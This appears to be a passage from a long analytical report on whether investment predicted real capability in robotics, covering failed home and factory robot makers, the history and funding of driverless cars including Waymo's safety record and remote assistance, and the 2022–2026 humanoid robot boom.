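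iRobot filed for bankruptcy that month, while it still had 42% of the American market for robot vacuums, as Liebergall (2025), in *Roomba bites the dust*, pointed out. Picea exchanged its debts for the whole company on January 23, 2026, and the old shares became worthless, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*. The robots carried on. Davis (2026), in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*, described a new American range in July, and iRobot (2026) announced a two-robot model called the Roomba Duo in September.

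### What a company's death reveals

| Robot | Did it do what its makers promised? | Did people buy it? | Did a cheaper product overtake it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baxter and Sawyer (Rethink) | Safe and easy to teach, but too imprecise for many factory jobs | About 1,000 by 2015, many for research | No, the more successful rival cost more |
| Jibo | Only in part; it talked but was little help | Not enough at $899 | Yes, the Amazon Echo |
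| Cozmo and Vector (Anki) | Yes as toys, no as lasting companions | More than 1.5 million | Not clearly |
| Kuri (Mayfield) | Unproven outside scripted demonstrations | Production stopped too early to tell | Not clearly |
| Pepper (SoftBank) | No, it was limited and unreliable | Fewer than 27,000, some for SoftBank's own shops | Not clearly |
| Roomba (iRobot) | Yes | Tens of millions | Yes, after about two decades |
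| Kiva's robots | Yes | Yes, including Amazon | No |
| Universal's arms | Yes | 25,000 by September 2018 | Not by 2018 |

The companies that closed or went bankrupt made very different robots, but in their last months all of them were depending on a deal that fell through. A Chinese buyer dropped Rethink for fear that American regulators would block the purchase. Jibo's new funding never came, Anki lost its investor, Mayfield found no partner, and Amazon's purchase of iRobot collapsed. The date a company closed or went bankrupt therefore marks when its funding stopped, and in at least two of these cases the buyer withdrew because of regulators whose concerns were unrelated to how well the robot worked.

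Foley & Lardner go further and say that most robotics failures are financial and operational, not technical. That is hard to test, because a robot that can't do its job will also make its company run out of money. Rethink closed because it ran out of money, but it lacked sales largely because of the springs in its robots.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of companies whose robots work as promised close or go bankrupt within fifteen years, compared with 80% of companies whose robots do not. Failure is then about 1.3 times as likely for a company whose robots do not work. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a company's robots did not work would raise that estimate only to 57% after learning that the company had closed. The reports from Rethink's customers are much better evidence than its closure, and they were available years earlier.

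A company's closure is even weaker evidence about a whole kind of robot. Rethink shut down a few days after Universal sold its 25,000th arm in September 2018. Rethink's technology also survived. The German company Hahn bought it and continued to offer Sawyer, and researchers kept using their Baxters. The roboticist Stefanie Tellex told Crowe that everyone in robotics research either has one "or has a friend with a Baxter".

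### Narrow tasks and general help

People often say that robots in this period succeeded at narrow tasks in controlled spaces and failed at general help in the home. The cases support the distinction between narrow tasks and general help fairly well. The Roomba and Kiva's robots each did one job, while Jibo, Kuri and Pepper were meant to have many uses but were not very useful for any of them.

The claim about controlled spaces is weaker. The Roomba works in ordinary, cluttered homes, and Baxter failed in factories. Universal doesn't fit the rule neatly either, since it sold one general-purpose arm and left customers and other companies to add the gripper and camera for each job. Most of that adaptation happened before the arm started work, so it then had only one narrow task to repeat.

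The consequences of a mistake explain these cases better. A Roomba can miss a spot without doing much harm, and a Kiva robot never has to grip anything fragile. Baxter's errors stopped a machine until someone came to help. People gradually lost interest in the social robots, though no single error ruined them. An investor could have checked for both problems by leaving a robot with a customer for three months and counting how often people had to help it and how often they still used it.

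### The missing companies

Eight products are far too few to measure how well funding predicts capability, and they are not a random sample. Jibo appeared on the cover of Time and Brooks presented Baxter on American television, so journalists investigated when the robots' makers closed, but hardly anyone investigates when a company with $2 million and no publicity closes.

There does not appear to be a complete list of funded robotics companies that records whether their robots worked. Commercial databases record funding. Foley & Lardner cite one, Tracxn, that lists 121 humanoid companies with a combined $6.89 billion in venture capital, but neither number measures what the machines can do. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf recorded only financial outcomes for the startups they studied.

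The nearest thing to a suitable dataset is small. Before the end of 2016, Demaitre checked on the home robots in a list called "Sweet Sixteen for 2016", along with others from that January's electronics show. Apart from a few familiar products such as the Roomba, most were not yet on sale. The list is useful because its compilers chose the robots before anyone knew how they would turn out, so it includes some that later disappeared quietly. But the check covered less than a year and recorded only availability, not funding. Jibo, which Demaitre counted as late, shipped the following autumn.

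Comparing famous failures with little-known successes can give the wrong answer even if every case history is correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investors give 100 robot companies a lot of money and 400 a little, and that 20 companies in each group build robots that work. The well-funded companies succeed 20% of the time and the others 5%, so heavy funding is a useful signal of success, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. Yet someone who had heard of only ten spectacular failures from the well-funded group and three modest successes from the other would conclude that heavy funding was a bad sign, because nobody wrote about the 380 lightly funded companies that failed.

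Refusals to invest are also hard to interpret. Andra Keay, who has followed the field since 2011, later looked up the early investors who had called robotics unfundable and found that the most common qualification in their biographies was a fine arts degree.

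## Driverless cars from 2009 to 2026

Driverless cars attracted far more money than home robots, and taxis without drivers now carry passengers every day in several American cities. These taxis arrived years later than almost every company had promised, and by then most of the companies that had raised the money were gone.

### From desert races to taxis

The modern effort began with prizes from the military research agency DARPA. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert, and the best entry drove a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. In 2007 six vehicles drove about 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base, among other moving cars. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started the project that later became Waymo.

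| Period | Money | What the cars could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004–2007 | DARPA prizes of up to $2 million | Finish a desert course, then drive in light traffic on a closed site |
| 2009–2015 | About $1.1 billion from Google | Drive on public roads with a safety driver; one blind passenger rode alone in 2015 |
| 2016–2019 | General Motors buys Cruise, Ford backs Argo AI, SoftBank puts $2.25 billion into Cruise | Mostly tests with safety drivers; Waymo tries a few cars with an empty driver's seat |
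| 2020–2021 | Funding for new transport technology peaks | Waymo opens a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix |
| 2022–2024 | Ford and Volkswagen close Argo; GM stops funding Cruise; Waymo raises $5.6 billion | Waymo expands to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin; Cruise runs in four cities, then stops |
| 2025–2026 | Waymo raises another $16 billion | More than half a million Waymo rides a week |

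Driverless cars could handle ordinary traffic long before anyone could run a service with them, largely because unusual situations kept arising. Gulf News' *The costly pursuit of self-driving cars continues* mentions test cars distracted by soap bubbles and road flares. In Austin, a cyclist balancing at a red light confused one of Google's cars.

Crashes are also too rare for a demonstration to reveal much about safety. Figures in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, imply that human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would have a 99.6% chance of finishing a 1,000-mile test without such a crash, and a car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 96% chance. The safer car is therefore only about 1.04 times as likely to complete the test without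 a crash.

### How much money went in

The best-known early total comes from Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars*, which counted nearly $80 billion in deals announced from August 2014 to June 2017. Ausick (2017) pointed out in *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* that one deal made up more than half of that total. The chip company Qualcomm had agreed to buy NXP, the largest supplier of chips to carmakers, for $47 billion. Qualcomm (2018) later announced that it was cancelling the deal and paying NXP a $2 billion termination fee.

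Ausick puts the Brookings total at $76 billion, or $29 billion without NXP. Intel's purchase of Mobileye, which mostly supplied driver-assistance systems for cars that people drive, accounts for $15.3 billion of that, leaving about $14 billion for everything else. The money in an acquisition goes to the old shareholders and doesn't necessarily fund new engineering.

McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* gives the widest count, $231 billion of disclosed investment in "autonomous" technology since 2010, across 612 companies. This is the best documented total, but it is much too high as a measure of what companies spent on driverless cars. McKinsey's *Looking under the hood* attributes recent growth in the category to large deals with chip companies and continued investment in driver assistance. The chip designer Arm ($31.5 billion) and Mobileye ($17.4 billion) are among the biggest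 recipients in the wider database, and both appear to be counted as "autonomous". The total also leaves out most of what carmakers spent internally.

Efrati's *Money Pit* made a narrower estimate, that 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion on developing fully self-driving cars by early 2020, with half of it spent by Waymo, Cruise and Uber. Waymo has since raised rounds of $5.6 billion and $16 billion, and Cruise went on losing money for nearly five more years. The direct cost of trying to build driverless cars is therefore probably above $40 billion, including money that Waymo has raised but not yet spent.

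Brookings also forecast from its total that investment in 2018 alone should be substantially more than $80 billion. Oliver Wyman's *2025’s Mobility Investment Radar Shows Surge In Funding* (2025) suggests that this was far too high, even though the two counts include different deals. In Oliver Wyman's count, funding for all new transport technology peaked at $88 billion in 2021, and the next highest year was 2024, at $54 billion.

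### What companies promised for 2017 to 2021

| Promise | Due | What was running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin of Google (2012): ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo drove volunteers around Phoenix with safety drivers, and tested a few cars without them |
| Elon Musk of Tesla (2016): a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
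| GM (2017): driverless taxis in large cities | 2019 | Cruise was still testing with safety drivers and postponed its launch |
| Musk (2019): more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | A few Tesla owners had test software |
| Ford (2016): large numbers of driverless taxis with no steering wheel | 2021 | Argo's cars carried passengers in Miami with safety drivers |

At the end of 2021, Waymo ran the only American taxi service open to the public with nobody at the wheel, and it covered part of the Phoenix area.

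Investment followed developers' promises quite closely. When SoftBank invested $2.25 billion in Cruise in May 2018, it was backing GM's plan to launch in 2019, according to Fortune's *Who's Winning the Self-Driving Car Race* (2018). Most other developers were aiming for 2020 or later. SoftBank was making one of the field's largest investments and could presumably ask to see anything it wanted, yet Cruise did not open a driverless service to the public until 2022.

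Late in 2020, Musk was still talking about robotaxis arriving that year. VSI Labs' *Robo Taxi Race* (2020) noted in October that Tesla had released its new software to a handful of experienced drivers, who had to keep their hands on the wheel.

Rodney Brooks, co-founder of iRobot and Rethink, keeps a chart of twenty predictions about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that eighteen have passed their dates and none has come true, even late. This is a strict reading, because Brooks does not count Waymo's service as driverless.

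### Argo AI and Cruise

Ford invested $1 billion in Argo in February 2017, and Volkswagen later invested too. Argo had begun driving a few cars without safety drivers when the two companies closed it in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its effort to driver-assistance systems.

Cruise got much further. At its height it ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024). In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise taxi then struck the same person and dragged them along the road. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. California suspended Cruise's permits, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*, and GM ended its robotaxi effort in December 2024. By then Cruise had accumulated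 more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016, on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Lincoln Daily News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous*.

Many observers judged the technology by these failures. Jalopnik's *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later* quotes an October 2022 Bloomberg report of an emerging consensus that people might have to wait decades longer for robotaxis, "or an eternity". After Cruise stopped running, the transport writer Christian Wolmar went further and said driverless cars had "failed miserably", as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Self Driving Cars Hit the Wall* (2023). Waymo's service was better evidence of what the technology could do, since it was already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco with nobody at the wheel.

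### Waymo in November 2026

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. Spread across the 4,488 vehicles in its latest recalls, that is about 16 rides per vehicle per day. Brooks cites an estimate that the fleet had about 1,800 vehicles in August 2025.

Waymo's main safety figure is that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo calculates this by comparing the number of such crashes its cars had with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and an expected 1,026 for human drivers.

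The company chose the method and did the calculation. The human number is an estimate for average drivers, some of whom are drunk or half asleep. A car could beat that average without being as safe as a sober, attentive person. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so results from older miles may not apply to the present system.

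In an independent check, researchers at IIHS reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 by hand and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own result.

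Some differences between the two groups probably make Waymo look better, and others make it look worse. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) notes that nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven without passengers, so there were fewer people to injure. Half of its crashes were on streets with limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. But the human miles included freeways, where crashes are much rarer per mile, and Waymo was not carrying passengers on freeways then. People also fail to report about half of all crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS results, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars seem very likely to be safer than average drivers on city streets.

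Waymo's cars have done much worse on freeways. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025, withdrew them in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, and gradually restored them from late July. Then, on November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco. Another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide.

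Two recalls followed on November 19, each apparently covering the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents from October 1 to November 6, three more on November 9, and no permanent fix by the end of the month. The other concerns police directing traffic by hand and follows a collision in which an officer's signals were briefly out of view. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on November 6. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds that federal investigators are examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after an update that should have prevented it.

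None of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so the 82% figure would not include them. A low crash rate is strong evidence of safety, but it does not reflect errors such as driving into a building site without hitting anyone.

### Whether the cars drive themselves

Brooks objects in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that companies promised cars that would drive themselves, while Waymo uses "three separate crews of humans". Customer agents take calls from passengers. Other remote staff can give a car instructions, such as to turn left instead of right. Gig workers using an app called Honk go out to stuck cars and earn about $20 for a job such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

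One of Brooks's encounters shows what the second group probably does. A delivery truck with a long load sticking out of the back was blocking a steep San Francisco street. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks stood in its way each time. Eventually it turned to face uphill, paused and drove off, which Brooks took to mean that a person had told it where to go. A human driver would have understood the situation much sooner.

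Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers who respond to requests from the car while it continues to do the driving. Brooks accepts that this differs from steering the car by remote control. IIHS classes the cars as Level 4, meaning they can do all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions. Brooks thinks a car that needs such help falls short of Level 4. Reimer similarly told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" but still rely on people passengers do not see.

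A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 tested the cars' dependence on this help. It put out traffic lights across much of the city, and stationary Waymos blocked many junctions. In a statement three days later, quoted by Brooks, Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but "may occasionally request a confirmation check". They had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. The cars sent so many requests at once that replies were late, which added to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service.

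Help that is cheap on a normal day can fail in a blackout, when cars ask for it more often. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, so about 17 people are busy at any moment. That is one person for every 60 cars, which costs far less than a driver in each. If a blackout makes every car ask once every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 people.

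Waymo called the checks a precaution from its early deployment, and said it would give the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. Brooks regards this as removing a safety feature because there were too few people to support it. The 7,000 crossings would be good evidence for Waymo's account if most happened without help, but Waymo did not say in its statement how many did. Few blocked junctions or crashes in a later blackout of similar size, with the checks removed, would be much better evidence.

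Waymo does not publish its intervention rate, and that figure would do much to settle how autonomous its cars are. Cruise admitted that people were intervening a few percent of the time. Brooks writes, without giving a source, that people believe cars ask for help every few miles. He also has a stake in the question, because he predicted in 2018 that a taxi service of this kind would not exist before 2032.

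Much of the disagreement is really about which promise to test.

| Promised capability | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A private car that takes its owner anywhere | Nobody sells one |
| A taxi with nobody at the wheel on city streets | In ordinary use in several American cities |
| The same taxi on freeways | Waymo offered it, and has withdrawn it twice |
| A taxi that never needs remote help | No company has shown one |

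Most of the later money was meant to produce a driverless taxi for city streets, which now exists. Waymo carries paying passengers with no one at the wheel. It acknowledges that it has remote staff, and it has not shown that it can operate without them. Whether the service earns more than it costs to run is still uncertain. Brooks put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year at the start of 2026, a month before the company raised $16 billion.

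### The direction and the date

In 2017 Brookings reported a consensus that wide deployment would come in "years rather than decades". Waymo opened its Phoenix service in 2020 and was providing more than half a million rides a week by 2026. Investors who shared that consensus were right about the direction, but if executives were promising large-scale service, investors who relied on their dates were wrong by about five years or more.

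A delay like that can ruin an investment even if the technology works. An investor who needs 20% a year must receive about 2.5 times as much if the payoff comes five years late. Venture funds usually have to return money to their backers after about ten years, so many could not have waited for Waymo's growth even if they had expected it.

The fall in investment was at least as misleading about capability as the boom, because it came just as the cars were becoming useful. Funding for new transport technology fell after 2021, and driverless cars' share of robotics investment had shrunk sharply by 2023. Yet Waymo opened in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

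One success is also weak evidence that investors usually put large sums into the right technologies. In the same period, they backed electric air taxis, putting $352 million into the German company Volocopter in a single round. PitchBook forecast $1.5 billion of revenue from air taxis in 2025. By Brooks's account, no air taxis were in commercial service in mid-2026.

### Whether the money found the winner

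Announced deals were a poor guide to which company would succeed. During the surge, GM and SoftBank invested in Cruise, and Ford invested in Argo. Waymo took no outside investment until 2020, so it was largely absent from counts of deals. Marcus describes the engineer Filip Piekniewski's tally of where roughly $100 billion had gone, in which six companies were out of business and three were struggling.

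Total spending was more informative. Waymo, Cruise and Uber were the three biggest spenders among Efrati's 30 companies, so anyone who backed all three would have backed the winner and two companies that gave up. According to VSI Labs, Uber spent $2.5 billion over five years and then sold its driverless car business. Among people who followed the field closely, the "smart money" had always been on Waymo, according to Jalopnik's *If Waymo Can't Do It Then I Wonder If Anyone Can*. That opinion probably came from watching the cars, and it was a better forecast than the list of funding rounds.

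### Whether the money caused the success

The basic capability came before the surge in investment. Google had spent perhaps $1.1 billion by 2015, though Ausick warns that this is probably low. That year, a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. Investors in 2016 may therefore have been reacting to progress that Google had already paid for.

Waymo needed another five years to turn that ride into a small public service, and about a decade and far more money to run a large one. Alphabet's money came mainly from advertising, so it did not run out when investors lost interest in driverless cars. Ford and GM faced the same delays and stopped. This looks like evidence that continued funding was necessary, although Alphabet may have kept paying because its engineers could see the cars were improving.

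No American company has launched a driverless taxi service cheaply. Brooks points out that large corporations owned all or part of the three companies that launched one, Cruise, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox (which is still small and was not yet charging for rides at the start of 2026). A small company with the right idea would probably have run out of money before 2020.

The surge's contribution is harder to establish because most of the companies it funded are gone. Their engineers moved to other firms, and their orders may have made sensors cheaper, both of which could have helped Waymo. Better neural networks for recognising objects also helped, though much of that research was unrelated to cars. Cruise had access to the same engineers, suppliers and research, but it failed despite more than $10 billion of investment.

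## Humanoid robots from 2022 to 2026

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote recently that teaching robots to handle objects "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that they also think there has been a real breakthrough. Waymo took about another decade after 2015 to run a large driverless service. If the comparison holds, the best robots can already do surprising things, but customers will wait years for robots that do them dependably.

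### Funding totals

State of AI reports $1.4 billion in humanoid funding for 2024, and the data company Dealroom reports nearly $12 billion for the first eleven months of 2026, but the two totals come from different counts. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Dealroom's figure is more than double its own total for 2025. F-Prime uses a wider category, "general purpose robotics", which Robotics & Automation News (2025) describes as humanoids and AI-driven machines.

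| Count | What it covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of AI | Humanoids | $1.4 billion | About $3 billion | – |
| F-Prime | Humanoids and other general-purpose robots | $2 billion | $5 billion, later $6.1 billion | – |
| Dealroom | Venture capital for humanoid startups | – | Under $6 billion | Nearly $12 billion by late November |

By Dealroom's count, funding a little more than doubled in a year, which is very fast growth. Comparing State of AI's 2025 figure with Dealroom's 2026 figure gives a misleading fourfold increase.

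A few companies account for much of the money. Figure's round of more than $1 billion made up a third of State of AI's total for 2025. Activant Capital points out that the company's $39 billion valuation slightly exceeded Goldman Sachs's forecast for the entire humanoid market in 2035. Investors valued a British company called Humanoid at $1.35 billion before it had begun its first trial deployments, according to Harper's *Humanoid Robot Funding Is Accelerating*.

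Huxiu's *具身机器人，凛冬将至* (2026) reports two totals for Chinese investment in "embodied intelligence" in the first half of 2026, one about twice the other. The category includes humanoids, robot dogs and the AI that controls them. One count has 322 deals worth 93.5 billion yuan (about $14 billion). The other includes only amounts that companies disclosed, and has 288 deals worth just over 46 billion yuan (about $7 billion). The 34 extra deals would have to average 1.4 billion yuan each to explain the gap, compared with 160 million for the others, so the first count probably includes large estimates for rounds of undisclosed size. The larger total also exceeds Dealroom's worldwide total for eleven months, because the Chinese category is much wider.

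The brokerage Zhongtai Securities, which put this investment at about 43.8 billion yuan by its own count, found that about half went to companies working mainly on the robots' AI and about an eighth to makers of complete robots.

Chinese funding then fell sharply. Investors made 91 deals worth 31.3 billion yuan in August, but only 19 deals worth 4.9 billion in the first half of October. Even doubled to cover a full month, the October amount is less than a third of August's. The long national holiday in October exaggerates the fall, but many of the deals companies announced that month dated from earlier in the year, which hides some of it.

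The fall is weak evidence about the robots, because investors had another reason to hold back. In early September, The Information reported that Chinese regulators were informally slowing some humanoid companies' stock listings, which would make it harder for early investors to sell. Someone close to an early funding round at Inhe, a robotics company now in bankruptcy proceedings, told a reporter that investors crowd in because they believe somebody will buy from them later, not necessarily because they believe in the market. This account fits the models of short-term investors better than the idea that funding reflects pooled knowledge about what robots can do.

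### What changed in the robots

Walking improved first. Engineers once wrote most of a robot's balancing rules by hand. Now they often train a neural network in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies of the robot practise at once and the program rewards the ones that stay upright, and then load the network into the real robot. At the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres. In 2026, a robot ran the distance in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person ever has.

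Small humanoids also became cheap. Daily Maverick reported that Bumi, made by the Chinese company Noetix, cost 9,998 yuan (about $1,500). The low price helps laboratories more than factories, because the robot has usually cost well under half of what a customer spends to put it to work, as in Hunt and Hunt's figures from the 1980s.

Robot foundation models did the most to raise hopes that humanoids could do useful work. The most common kind, a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. Developers start with a neural network already trained on text and pictures, then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks by remote control. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who has worked with Brooks, said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that the initial training helps because a model that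 has already learned what a teapot and water are does not need to be taught basic geometry before it learns to fill the teapot.

This method can handle objects that earlier robots could not. The welding robots of 1980 repeated fixed positions, which does not work for a towel that crumples differently every time. A network trained on hundreds of crumpled towels can learn to tug at a corner and check whether the towel lies flat.

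Newer models need less preparation for each task. OODA Loop reports that π0.7, a model from the San Francisco startup Physical Intelligence, directed robots through tasks it had not been trained on, which surprised the company's researchers (*Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*). In August 2026 the startup Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after one human demonstration.

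### Why walking is easier than handling objects

Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". Simulating walking requires accurate models of a hard surface and one robot, which its makers know in detail. For kitchen work, the simulation must also model pillows, bags of chips and glasses of water, which all respond differently when gripped.

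Walking is also easier to score than handling objects. A program can immediately detect whether a simulated robot has fallen, but it is much harder to write a rule for whether a robot has made a bed properly. Developers therefore depend on human demonstrations to train robots to handle objects, and they can collect these only as fast as people can perform them.

Acrobatics are poor evidence that a robot can do a job. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, thinks that handling objects accounts for more than 90% of the value in robotics. People tend to assume that an acrobatic robot can also handle objects because they judge it as they would a person, and a person who can do a backflip can certainly pick up a can of Coke.

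Walking is not fully solved either. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool down, by one analyst's account. At that rate, it would work between a third and 60% of the time. Most legged robots also fall over if they lose power, so many companies have put their humanoids on wheels.

### Tests of handling objects

In September 2025 Holson published a list of 15 household tasks for robots, such as opening doors, peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest ones. Within three and a half months, Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, had completed 10 of the tasks according to Understanding AI, or 11 according to Scientific American.

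Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all tasks. The company trained its model separately for each task, using 176 examples to teach it to turn a sock inside out. The company says it collected under nine hours of data for most tasks, did not do everything it could to raise the success rate, and got results that were "often not consistent". In January 2026 Holson published harder tasks, including hammering a nail and catching an egg. By September, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

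Robots did better when they practised one job. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence reported that its model had run a laundry robot at a commercial cleaner without help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, someone would need to help for about 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift. One person could in theory look after 12 such robots, but only if no two needed help at the same time.

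Independent tests of the models have often produced lower success rates. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, ran several models on real arms, with 40 or 44 attempts at each task. Success ranged from 8% on a precise Lego task to 65% on arranging objects. An earlier Physical Intelligence model succeeded in only 22% of attempts at the arranging task. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general models on tasks that required common sense and that they had not been trained on. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and success fell below 20% when something hid or covered the object. Models with different designs failed in the same ways, so the cause is probably something they share, such as their training data.

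In November 2026, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and Chen, 2026) reported far better results from a different approach, in which a general AI model commanded the robot directly and adjusted its actions as the task unfolded. Without any practice, the model succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials across twelve tasks. A strong vision-language-action model failed 20 times as often, and a model that also predicts what will happen next failed 15 times as often, which implies failure rates of about 74% and 56%. Those rates agree fairly well with the poor results in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*.

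With only 108 trials, the true failure rate could be from about 1% to 9%. At the measured rate of 3.7%, a robot that did one task a minute would fail about 18 times in an eight-hour shift. That is too often for most factories, but the result is still a large advance in robots' ability to do unfamiliar tasks. The advance depended on general AI models, which investors had mostly funded for other reasons, so humanoid funding would have been a poor guide to when it would come.

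### How to read a demonstration video

In October 2024 Tesla's Optimus humanoids walked among guests and served drinks at a company event. Elon Musk told the guests that this was "not a canned video", but people were apparently controlling the robots remotely. The event showed that the hardware could serve a drink, but it revealed almost nothing about whether the software could do so without human control.

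Remote control is therefore the first thing to check for. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises being very doubtful unless a company states explicitly that the robot is completely autonomous. Patel also recommends checking the playback speed, since video played at four times normal speed can make a very slow robot look competent.

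Staging is harder to spot. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that general robot models usually cope better with changes in lighting or background than with changes in the camera's angle or the starting positions of the robot and objects. A video of a robot doing the same task in five different rooms may therefore be less impressive than it looks, especially if the objects always start in the same place. Roboticists at an Nvidia conference in March 2026 admired a robot from Generalist that put a phone into its box, largely because the company said it had only a few days to prepare and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall.

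Companies can also choose which attempt to show. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in three takes, while one that succeeds 99% of the time is almost certain to have one. A single good take chosen from three therefore favors the more reliable robot by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. But if the company films ten attempts in a row without a cut and all ten succeed, the ratio is more than 600, because the less reliable robot would do that only about once in 700 tries.

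Even ten successes in a row cover only one version of the task. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass is much harder than doing one backflip on stage, and that only large-scale tests in real settings can measure that ability. Andrei Danescu, who runs the warehouse robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that anyone can put together a demonstration, and suggested looking for robots that have worked at a hundred sites for a year or two.

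Videos can also make funding a weaker indicator of what robots can do. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, told Ars Technica that people assume a robot that dances can do whatever a human dancer can, and that many startups "kind of prey on that" to raise money. Hurst has an interest in saying so, because his company competes with those startups and sells a robot that moves boxes. But to the extent that he is right, a viral video and the funding round that follows it are not independent evidence of what the robot can do.

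### How many robots companies shipped, and to whom

Shipments have grown even faster than funding. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Other counts for the same months vary:

- TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives 19,100, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global.
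- Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000, from the research firm IDC.
- ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance that puts shipments by Chinese companies alone at more than 30,000.

All of the shipment counts show rapid growth, and China dominates. The two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, are both Chinese and shipped about three-quarters of the robots in Counterpoint's count.

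More than 60% of the robots in that count went to entertainment, performance, research or the production of training data. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as greeting visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together roughly 4,000 robots. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reported that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more humanoids in the third quarter, and that most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

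A humanoid that performs every weekend for a paying theme park is a real deployment, and it can do its job. But most of the investment is in robots for manual work, so the success of robot performers is a poor test of whether humanoids can do that work.

Manufacturing looks slightly larger by revenue, probably because factories buy bigger and more expensive machines than entertainers do. It accounted for 17% of humanoid sales revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*.

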